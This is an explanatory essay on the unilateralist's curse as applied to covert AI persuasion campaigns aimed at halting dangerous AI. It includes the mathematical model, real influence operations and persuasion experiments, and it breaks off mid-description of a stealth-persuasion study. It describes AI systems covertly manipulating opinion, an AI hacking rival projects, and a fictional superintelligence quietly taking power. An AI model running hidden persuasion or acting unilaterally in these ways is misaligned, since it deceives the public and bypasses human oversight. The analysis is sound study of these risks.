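# The unilateralist's curse and covert AI persuasion campaigns

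## What is a covert AI persuasion campaign, and why would anyone run one to prevent catastrophe?

A covert AI persuasion campaign is an organised effort to change people's opinions with messages that an AI writes or speaks, while the organiser hides who is behind the messages, what they are for, or that an AI produced them. Propagandists are the obvious users, but people with good intentions might run one too. Hundreds of scientists have endorsed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies that risk. Someone who takes the risk seriously and controls a persuasive AI might secretly use it to change the minds of voters or political leaders, so that governments stop the most dangerous AI development in time.

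Suppose ten organisations each have an AI that could run a hidden campaign of this kind, and all ten want a halt to dangerous AI development. Nine conclude that a campaign would do harm. They may expect someone to expose it, after which the public would distrust every warning about AI, including honest ones, or they may think that a halt obtained this way would restrain only the careful developers. The tenth organisation looks at much the same facts and thinks the campaign would work. It needs nobody's help or permission, so if every organisation acts on its own judgement, the campaign goes ahead despite the nine refusals.

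This can go wrong even if the tenth organisation is well-meaning and careful. The effect of a secret campaign on world politics is very hard to estimate, so ten honest estimates will vary, and whether the campaign happens depends on the highest of them. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the step happens too often, because the decision falls to whoever overrates it most. The tenth organisation might be right and the other nine wrong, but its leaders would probably feel about as sure if they were mistaken.

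A "capable actor" is any person, company, state or other body that could run such a campaign without anyone else's help or permission. All ten organisations are capable actors, including the nine that refrain.

### What the campaign hides

A campaign can conceal its source, its purpose or its use of AI without concealing all three. If the tenth organisation posts its arguments through accounts that pose as ordinary citizens, readers do not know the source. If it gives the public a free AI tutor that steers conversations towards a halt, users know who made the tutor and that it is a machine, but not its purpose. If an AI writes a letter to a minister and a real supporter who agrees with every word signs it, the letter conceals only the AI's role. An organised campaign that conceals any one of the three is covert, however minor the concealment, so a campaign of such letters would count even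 though many people would hardly call them deceptive.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) points out that ordinary research on general language tasks has already produced systems that could serve what propaganda researchers call "influence operations". It adds that new abilities, such as writing long persuasive arguments, could emerge without anyone having predicted them. An organisation could therefore gain the ability to run an influence operation without setting out to build a persuasive system.

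The tenth organisation could instead advocate openly, publishing the same arguments under its own name and saying that its AI drafted them. Readers could then allow for the organisation's interests. An interview on AI advice by 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, includes the example of someone deciding how to regulate Google or OpenAI who consults ChatGPT and gets a recommendation very favourable to OpenAI, which made it. That person has reason to doubt the advice, but can recognise this only by knowing who made ChatGPT. An organiser who hides the source of a message deprives readers of this useful doubt, even if every argument in the message is sound.

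Manipulation, a different fault, is influence that bypasses the listener's reasoning, for instance by exploiting loneliness or fear instead of giving reasons. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on the dangers of persuasive AI, proposes a test for "highly competent persuasion". A person learns at the start that the speaker is an AI, that it can produce fake but realistic videos, and that it may be lying. They talk for as long as the person likes. The AI passes if there is about an even chance that the person ends up trusting it above other sources of information, at least for the next few days. The test shows how little manipulation depends on secrecy, because the person's judgement may fail even though they know everything a covert campaign would hide about the speaker's nature.

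So a campaign can manipulate openly, or hide its source while offering only good reasons. A scrupulous organisation would intend the second kind, but it may be hard to keep to. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, it is difficult to train a system to explain correctly rather than merely persuade, and this is a special case of the alignment problem, the general problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Developers who train a system on naive customer feedback tend to get one that tells people what they want to hear. An organisation that keeps whichever messages change the most minds would be applying a similar pressure, and could drift into manipulation without anyone there choosing to.

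### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

People who worry about AI catastrophe distinguish between pivotal acts and pivotal processes. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, describes a pivotal act as a single large action by one person, institution or AI system that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. A pivotal process brings about the same change piecemeal, through many people and institutions. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any hardware that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in their own jurisdictions. Critch thinks the process is safer, which Yudkowsky disputes.

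The older definition requires a larger effect. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, reserves the term for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later or, in more recent usage, for events that guarantee a win or make one drastically more likely. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which a black ace is a superintelligence that destroys us and a red ace is a benign one. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, but one that slows the deal by 1% changes nothing important. Arbital keeps the definition narrow because people are tempted to call any helpful contribution pivotal, and *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* complains that most people picked up the phrase from context and never read the entry.

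Most persuasion would not qualify by that standard. A campaign that made voters somewhat more worried about AI would add to a large pool of other influences on policy, which is the kind of contribution that Arbital's definition excludes. The entry treats even a unified world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, and its list of potential pivotal acts includes no persuasion. A campaign would be pivotal in the strict sense only if it ended in a halt that governments enforced and kept enforcing.

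Covert persuasion also fits neither of Critch's categories neatly, because it would be a pivotal act that looked like a pivotal process. In a pivotal process, scientists, journalists and voters might argue under their own names for years until parliaments vote for a halt. A successful campaign by the tenth organisation would look much the same from outside, with opinion seeming to shift in many places at once and parliaments still voting. But one actor would have chosen the direction, and the people taking part would not know whether they were in a pivotal act or a pivotal process.

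### Why persuasion appeals to people who reject force

The argument for drastic action starts from the claim that one developer's restraint may not prevent a catastrophe. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, imagines a leading AI company, "Magma", that is within a year of building an AI powerful enough to transform the world. Magma may lose control of its system if it goes ahead, which Karnofsky calls action risk, but if it holds back, someone less careful may build the same thing, which he calls inaction risk. MIRI's essay gives a starker version of inaction risk, in which five other actors can destroy the world two years after the leading actor can. On this view, a careful developer has to influence what everyone else does.

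Yudkowsky's standard example of how much power that would take is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI systems run, though he says explicitly that he is not recommending it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a more modest use of force, in which an AI sabotages rival projects by breaking into their software and then monitors the world for new ones, and warns that the attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear conflict. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, another post by Critch, asks what the team would do the day after melting the chips, when every government would regard it as an enemy and countries would rebuild the factories. To keep the halt in place, the team would have to defeat the world's armies and then either take over the existing governments or persuade them to go along.

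If using force would still require persuading people in the end, starting with persuasion is tempting. Persuasion destroys no property and kills nobody. Legislatures and regulators would stop the dangerous activity through ordinary law. Persuasion also seems to require no permission, since no one needs a licence to argue for a policy.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* defends a distinction between the violence of a well-functioning state, which citizens can foresee and avoid, as the state intends, and other violence. If a parliament enacted a halt, lawful force of this kind would back it. But a secret campaign that produced the vote would lack the features that make lawful force tolerable, because its targets could not foresee or avoid it. The campaign still wouldn't be violence, but that doesn't show that it needs no permission, which is a separate and much weaker claim.

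Critch goes further and counts such campaigns as force. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), a project acts "forcibly" if it violates private property or "public communication norms". Critch's examples include hacking, the physical destruction of hardware, and "social sabotage", meaning automatically generated media campaigns to shut competitors down by legal means. A later passage mentions "brainwashing campaigns" alongside explosives. Even readers who would not call this force can accept Critch's underlying point that an AI company flooding public debate to close its rivals is doing something to people who have not agreed to it. Critch instead recommends open persuasion, in which a company that discovers surprising capabilities demonstrates them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and lets those outsiders help bring about regulation.

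### What people have actually proposed

Few explicit proposals exist for using a well-aligned AI for covert persuasion to prevent catastrophe, and none is developed. The idea appears as a target of ridicule, a passing phrase and a device in fiction. The proposals that have been developed are for something more open.

In MIRI's 2022 essay, Yudkowsky mocks the idea of "setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter" to improve public understanding with scientifically literate arguments. He predicts that this would be "cool" but would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He reasons that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to overcome opponents who do not want the problem solved and are about as capable as its owners; otherwise the owners could already have done the job without it. The example is dated, since it was written before GPT-4 existed, and it concerns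 patient public argument and does not mention concealment or messages tailored to each reader.

Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky counts a system as already dangerous if it is smart enough to treat humans as "manipulable machinery" and can exchange messages with them. Together, the two passages imply that an AI persuader would be either too weak to matter or so strong that its owners could not safely rely on it, because it could persuade them too.

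Karnofsky comes closest to a positive plan. Magma could use aligned AI to produce evidence and demonstrations of the risk, to design a system of global governance and a "compelling set of arguments" for it, and to advocate good regulation in partnership with a suitable government or international body. If testing showed a serious threat, Magma should use the evidence to argue for slower development everywhere. None of this is secret, and Karnofsky wants the AI systems involved to be honest. The sequel, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, mentions "persuasion techniques" once, alongside surveillance and weapons, among the technologies that advanced AI might develop and that could help governments suppress dangerous systems. Karnofsky does not say whom the governments would persuade, or whether they would do it openly.

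A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* asked what would follow the melting of the chips. In the commenter's view, persuading governments comes after the use of force and does not replace it. The commenter also doubts that an AI able to do all of this safely would be much easier to create than a fully "friendly" one, meaning an AI that reliably wants what is good for people.

One has to turn to a story about a villain for a detailed picture of a campaign at full strength. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) follows a power-hungry executive whose company has built a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. In a comment on the scenario, Kastner describes the system as spread across the internet, nudging opinion everywhere at once and tailoring each nudge to what it has learned about a particular person's emotional triggers. Kastner replaced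 the military coup in an earlier draft with persuasion, reasoning that a system able to defeat an army could probably manage something subtler.

The executive wants power and has no interest in preventing a catastrophe, so the story isn't a proposal, but it does bear on Yudkowsky's dilemma. Kastner tentatively thinks that an AI wouldn't need superhuman skill, and that one as good at politics as the best humans would already have a strong chance if it also knew what every important person wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way. If that is right, some systems would be strong enough to sway a country and perhaps still weak enough to control, and the ten organisations could have such systems. Kastner's view is a judgement unsupported by measurements, and Kastner also stresses that the executive starts out with power and prestige, which a covert campaigner could not openly use.

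The most relevant difference between these writers here is whom they put in charge. Kastner's executive decides alone. Karnofsky gives a large part to an imagined international agency, which would recommend drastic measures for governments to carry out, and he assumes that the company and the agency are both good actors and trust each other. Even so, he says in a footnote to *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* that the bar should be high for deploying a risky system to forestall a worse one, because an actor "might naturally be biased" towards thinking that the world is better off if it moves first. The ten organisations have no such agency above them, and nine of them do not know what the tenth is planning. Someone could run the campaign, but who should decide whether it happens?

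## Why does the most optimistic actor decide for everyone?

If nobody takes charge, each of the ten organisations decides for itself. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) built a simple mathematical model of what happens then. The model covers any what they call "unilateralist situation", where each member of a group can start or spoil something regardless of what the others think.

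### How the model works

A campaign has a true value, V*, which is its net benefit to everyone and is negative if the campaign would do more harm than good. Nobody knows V*, so each of N actors estimates it and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V* plus a random error d, and the actors' errors are independent. In this model, one campaign is enough to produce the whole effect, and its value is the same whoever runs it.

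Take a harmful campaign, for which V* is below zero. An actor wrongly approves of it if V* + d is greater than zero, which means that d must be greater than −V*. In other words, the actor's error has to be in the campaign's favour and larger than the harm. If F(x) stands for the probability that an error is no larger than x, then the probability that any given actor makes this mistake is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

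Each actor correctly holds back with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N hold back is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The campaign happens unless all of them hold back, so the probability that it happens is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

As N grows, (1 − p)^N approaches zero and P approaches 1. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas prove in *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), the working paper behind the published article, that this always happens unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it. In that case, no actor ever makes a bad enough mistake, and adding more actors changes nothing.

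### What happens with ten organisations

For their worked examples, Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation then serves as the unit of value. A campaign with V* = −1 does harm about as large as the typical misjudgement of it, and one with V* = −2 does twice as much. The formula gives these probabilities that a harmful campaign goes ahead:

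| Number of actors | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 90% |

At V* = −1, each of the ten organisations would reject the campaign 84% of the time, yet the campaign goes ahead 82% of the time. Even with just four actors, the probability that it goes ahead is 49.9%, though Bostrom and colleagues describe it as passing 50%.

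When V* = −1, exactly one of the ten organisations approves about a third of the time. In most of the remaining bad cases, two or three approve. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54 units above the truth, or about +0.54, so the most optimistic organisation will often think the campaign is clearly worthwhile.

For a given number of actors, the risk depends only on the size of the harm relative to the errors. If the organisations halved their typical error, a campaign at V* = −1 would move to the last column of the table, and the risk with ten actors would fall from 82% to 21%. Careful research therefore helps a good deal. But when errors are large compared with what is at stake, as they may well be for a secret campaign, the first column applies.

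The group is poor at refraining from bad campaigns, but it almost always launches good ones. If V* = +1, a single organisation would wrongly hold back 16% of the time, but the campaign fails to happen only if all ten make that mistake, and the probability of that is about one in a hundred million.

Ten conscientious organisations, each acting on its own estimate, can do about half as much good as one would do alone. Suppose that campaigns are as likely to be good as bad, and that their true values follow the same bell curve as the errors in the estimates. One organisation acting alone would then produce an average benefit of 0.28 units per campaign considered, while ten would produce 0.14. Someone who always knew the true value would produce 0.40. Bostrom and colleagues do not give these figures, but they follow from assumptions that the paper uses.

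### Good motives and unbiased estimates are not enough

In the model, the curse arises even when every actor is altruistic. Selfish actors can make further mistakes, as Bostrom and colleagues note in the working paper, because what benefits them may harm everyone else.

The organisations do not have to be biased either. Each is as likely to underrate the campaign as to overrate it. The bias appears only at the group level, because if one organisation underrates the campaign and holds back, any of the other nine can still launch it, but they can't reverse a launch by one that overrates it. Optimism would make the problem worse, and even general pessimism would not remove it. If all ten organisations underrated every campaign by a full unit, a campaign at V* = −1 would look to them, on average, like one at V* = −2, and it would still go ahead 21% of the time. With a hundred equally pessimistic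 organisations, it would go ahead 90% of the time.

The argument depends more heavily on the assumption that everyone shares one idea of the common good. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, an online essay critical of the argument, points out that the conclusion no longer follows if actors have different values. One organisation might accept almost any deception to make human extinction slightly less likely, while another might think that secretly steering voters is gravely wrong in itself. They could agree about every consequence of a campaign and still disagree about whether to run it. There would then be no single V* for them to estimate, and calling the keener organisation mistaken would be misleading. Still, the ten organisations share a goal and differ mostly about whether a campaign would achieve it, so the model covers much of their disagreement.

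Bostrom and colleagues offer historical examples. Many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia before the landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859. He expected little harm, but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1979, staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments knew and all four had kept secret. The staff thought that ending the secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the weapon. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge the magazine's decision, so this example illustrates how one actor can override the rest without showing that the actor was wrong.

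Later research supports the rabbit story but complicates it. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared the genes of 187 rabbits and traced the invasion to Austin's consignment of 24. They also describe many earlier introductions over some 70 years, mostly of domestic rabbits, that failed to spread. So one person's decision did cause the disaster. But the harm depended on whose rabbits they were, whereas the model assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. The earlier failures may also have made Austin's optimism look reasonable.

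### The highest bid and the majority vote

The unilateralist's curse has the same structure as the winner's curse, which economists knew about long before philosophers named the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several companies bid for the right to drill in an oil field of uncertain size that is worth the same to all of them. Even if their estimates are right on average, the winner is usually the company that overestimated the field most, so it tends to pay too much. This problem gets worse with more bidders. Unlike a winning bidder, which harms itself, an overoptimistic campaigner harms everyone.

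A bidder can avoid the winner's curse by asking what the field is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest, and lowering its bid to match. A campaigner can likewise discount its own estimate before acting. People often fail to do this when money is at stake. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) includes results from laboratory experiments by Holt and Sherman, in which participants bid for an object whose value only the seller knew. The seller accepted a bid only if it was high enough, so a successful bid was a sign that the object might not be worth much. The average bid was 3.78, whereas fully rational bidders would have offered about 3.00. In a version where careless and careful reasoning both lead to a bid of about 2, the average was 2.03. This suggests that participants could work out a sensible bid but overlooked what winning implied about the object's value.

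The curse also contrasts with a more encouraging result from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If voters judge independently and each has the same probability, greater than one half, of being right, then the majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches certainty.

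The ten organisations meet these conditions when V* = −1, since each is right 84% of the time. The same ten judgements lead to wrongly approving the campaign about 0.2% of the time if six or more organisations must agree, but 82% of the time if any one may act alone. Adding organisations widens this gap. As the group grows, the average estimate moves closer to V*, while the highest estimate moves further above it, from 1.16 units with five actors to 2.51 with a hundred.

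Condorcet's theorem explains why voting looks like an obvious remedy, but both the theorem and the basic model of the curse assume that individuals' errors are independent.

### When everyone has read the same arguments

The judgements of people who worry about AI are probably not independent, because many of them read the same essays and listen to the same few experts. If an influential essay overstates how long a change in public opinion lasts, all ten organisations may overrate a campaign for the same reason, even if they are kept apart. Dietrich's *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, just before the financial crisis. They shared theoretical assumptions and had seen the same apparently safe bank balance sheets, so their errors could coincide even if they never spoke to one another.

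In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors are likely to have overlapping information, but they do not calculate what this does to the curse. The extension that follows is an original calculation and does not come from their paper. It splits each actor's error into a part that everyone shares, S, and a part that is the actor's own, e:

d = √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · e

S and all the e's are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The correlation between any two actors' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Each actor's total error still has a standard deviation of 1, so an actor on its own is as reliable as before.

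Suppose for a moment that S has some fixed value. The errors that remain are independent, so the earlier reasoning applies, and the probability that all N actors hold back is again one actor's probability of holding back, raised to the power N. Averaging over every value that S might take gives

P = 1 − E[ Φ( (−V* − √ρ · S) / √(1 − ρ) )^N ]

where Φ is F for the standard bell curve and E means the average over S. With ρ = 0.5 and V* = −1, the expression inside Φ simplifies to √2 − S. For ten actors, P comes to about 54%, down from 82%.

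This average combines very different cases. If the shared error is zero, the campaign goes ahead 56% of the time. If everyone has read something that makes campaigns look better than they are, so that S = +1, each organisation has a 34% chance of approving, and the campaign goes ahead 98% of the time. If the shared reading makes campaigns look worse by the same amount, the campaign goes ahead 8% of the time. The ten organisations therefore tend to be too cautious or too willing as a group, and none of them can detect the shared error by comparing itself with the others.

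The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. With ten actors at V* = −1, P is about 70% if the correlation is 0.2 and 37% if it is 0.8. It falls to the 16% of a single actor only if everyone makes exactly the same error. At a correlation of 0.5, P still rises with the number of actors, to 65% with twenty and 84% with a hundred.

So far shared errors look like good news, because ten organisations that think alike are less likely to include one reckless exception. But they also make it less useful for the organisations to ask one another. Suppose that the ten could compare their estimates honestly and run the campaign only if the average was above zero. At V* = −1, the chances that the harmful campaign goes ahead would be:

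| Who decides | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One actor alone | 16% | 16% |
| Any of ten actors | 82% | 54% |
| The average of ten estimates | 0.08% | 9% |
| The average of an unlimited number of estimates | 0% | 8% |

Averaging cancels the errors particular to each actor, because some are too high and others too low, but it leaves the shared error, which pushes every estimate in the same direction. The variance of the average error (the square of its standard deviation) is ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, which falls toward ρ as N grows. Consultation still cuts the risk from 54% to 9%, but after ten opinions, asking more people who have read the same things helps very little.

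Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved a similar limit for juries. They imagine the wind blowing an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. If all the jurors see only this evidence, the majority of a larger jury is more likely to interpret it well, but the evidence is still misleading. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually less than one. A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) gives the corresponding limit for any group with a shared cause of error. By this theorem, a majority vote of an unlimited number of the organisations would still approve the harmful campaign 8% of the time, the same limit as for averaging.

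Statisticians express this loss as a number of independent opinions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources with correlated errors are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, often far fewer. If k sources have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent sources. Ten organisations with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.8 independent ones when they pool their estimates. Reading the same arguments reduces the value of pooling more than it reduces the danger of the curse, because these ten organisations are still as dangerous as four or five independent actors, the number it would take to reach 54%.

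Correlations of this size do occur, at least among AI systems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The questions did not involve political forecasting, so the figure does not transfer directly to persuasion campaigns. But an organisation with a persuasive AI would probably also use AI to predict a campaign's effects, and Kohli's result suggests that a second opinion from a different company's model would be less independent than it seems.

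Agreement can still be useful evidence. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises work by Krishna Ladha, who found conditions under which a majority with correlated votes still does better than its average member. The strength of the evidence depends on why people agree. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion on a topic from a single guru. The guru's view then has a huge majority behind it, although only one person has thought about the question. Similarly, if the nine organisations reject the campaign because they all trust the same sceptical analyst, their refusals count for much less than nine separate investigations would.

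### When one refusal is enough

The same mathematics works in reverse when an undertaking needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. She is a spoiler, someone who can stop a joint undertaking alone. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support. Vetoes often serve national interests, but some may reflect an honest belief that the resolution would do harm.

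Suppose the ten organisations consider a joint public warning about AI, which would carry weight only if all of them signed it. The warning would do good, with a true value of +1, but each organisation has a 16% chance of underrating it badly enough to refuse. The probability that at least one refuses is then 82%, the same figure as for a harmful campaign at V* = −1. The most pessimistic organisation decides for everyone, so the group does too little instead of too much.

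An agreement can still fail after everyone has signed it. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a study of how agreements form and dissolve, notes that an agreement between sovereign parties needs every signature to come into force, but almost any such agreement lets a single party withdraw. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, allows withdrawal. Unless a court or another outside body can enforce the agreement, the most pessimistic member's doubts threaten a joint undertaking for as long as it lasts.

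A group can face both problems at once. Any of the ten organisations could start a covert campaign alone, and anyone who learned of it could spoil it by leaking the secret.

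## How many actors could run such a campaign, and what would it achieve?

The unilateralist's curse gets worse as the number of capable actors grows and as their estimates become less reliable. Evidence from 2026 indicates that many groups can already run some kind of covert AI persuasion campaign, and that careful people can still reach very different conclusions about how much it would achieve.

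### Who can already run one

State-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms used AI to operate thousands of fake social media accounts, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). They reportedly used open models from China, which anyone can download and modify. One of the firms, IntelEye, had about 1,000 working accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election. Its co-founder told the newspaper that the firm was doing defensive research on AI misuse and that the accounts were not very successful.

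OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). That count includes only the operations OpenAI caught. An operator who runs an open model has no supplier who could notice the campaign and close their account. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that China's strategy for such operations emphasises open models that operators run themselves.

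People who lack the skill to run a campaign can pay someone else to run one. OpenAI thinks a private technology company serving provincial governments probably ran one of the Chinese operations, and that an Iranian one looked like an influence campaign for hire. The price may not be a great obstacle. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Persuading a million voters would then cost $48 million to $75 million, which many companies and some individuals could afford. The estimate excludes the cost of staying hidden.

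None of this gives a value for N, the number of actors in the mathematical model. N includes only actors who could run a campaign and would consider doing so for everyone's benefit, and none of these operators seems to have been trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. But the exact number matters less than one might expect. If a campaign's harm is about as large as the typical error in judging it, the probability that someone runs it is 29% with two independent actors, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. The technology would allow N to be well above ten, but whether that many well-meaning actors would seriously consider deceiving the public is a guess.

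### How far real operations have reached

OpenAI rates the operations it exposes on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation's messages spread. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, an early report, covered five operations and rated none above 2, the level for activity on several platforms that does not break out into authentic communities. Some later operations went further:

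| Operation | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|
| Five operations in the early report | 2 or lower |
| Chinese campaigns on US data centres and technology policy, June 2026 | 1 |
| Iranian social media comments, October 2026 | 2 |
| Iranian articles under false names, October 2026 | 4 |
| Russian operation in Latin America, October 2026 | 5 |

The last three ratings come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian operation is the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI has disrupted. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and that some of its false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. One story reached the Peruvian and Polish press and drew a response from a Polish member of the European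 Parliament. The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but its social media comments attracted little attention.

AI may have contributed little to the Russian operation's reach. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), the operation also controlled a research centre that published more than 60 articles, many of them containing original work by local researchers who apparently did not know who employed them.

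OpenAI found that stories placed in established media reached more people than fake accounts did, as NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also reports. This complicates the idea of a capable actor, defined as one who needs nobody's help or permission. The operations with the greatest reach still needed the help of editors and researchers, who could have refused if secrecy had not kept the truth from them.

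The Chinese campaigns are the closest real counterpart to the campaign the tenth organisation is considering, because they tried to influence American policy on AI. One set of accounts posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Most of the posts that OpenAI found drew little or no visible response. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, because it has an interest in data centres and believes that a second set of accounts, which criticised American tariffs and technology policy, probably belonged to a network that spread false claims about ChatGPT. But a company that wanted to exaggerate the threat would be unlikely to rate the campaigns' impact too low.

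Even a high rating would not show that an operation changed anyone's mind, since a false story can travel far because people are refuting it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's human-run 2016 operation on Twitter, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, who include Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, expect coordinated groups of AI agents to overcome some of the limits of human labour. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect on public opinion as an open question, even though AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns.

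### What AI persuasion achieves in experiments

Experiments can measure changes of opinion directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those in a control group that had chatted about something non-political.

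The human side was strong. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The 19 professional canvassers typically had some 10,000 conversations behind them. The best performers in each of these groups could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still did better on average against every group:

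| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

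Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage mainly to how much information it supplied. When they limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered less than quantity, and participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An organisation that wanted to persuade only with true claims would therefore probably have to enforce that standard itself.

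When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Some effect on attitudes lasted for months, but support for a halt to AI development might have to last through several elections.

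These results also come from people whom researchers paid to hold a conversation. An earlier study that Simon describes, with more than 42,000 British participants, found that conversations with AI moved attitudes by about 10 points and were 41% to 52% more effective than single, static messages. A campaign that could only post messages and hope that people read them would probably have a smaller effect than either study found.

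### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In the "stealth" group, the assistant argued against the person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the assistant without covert persuasion, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

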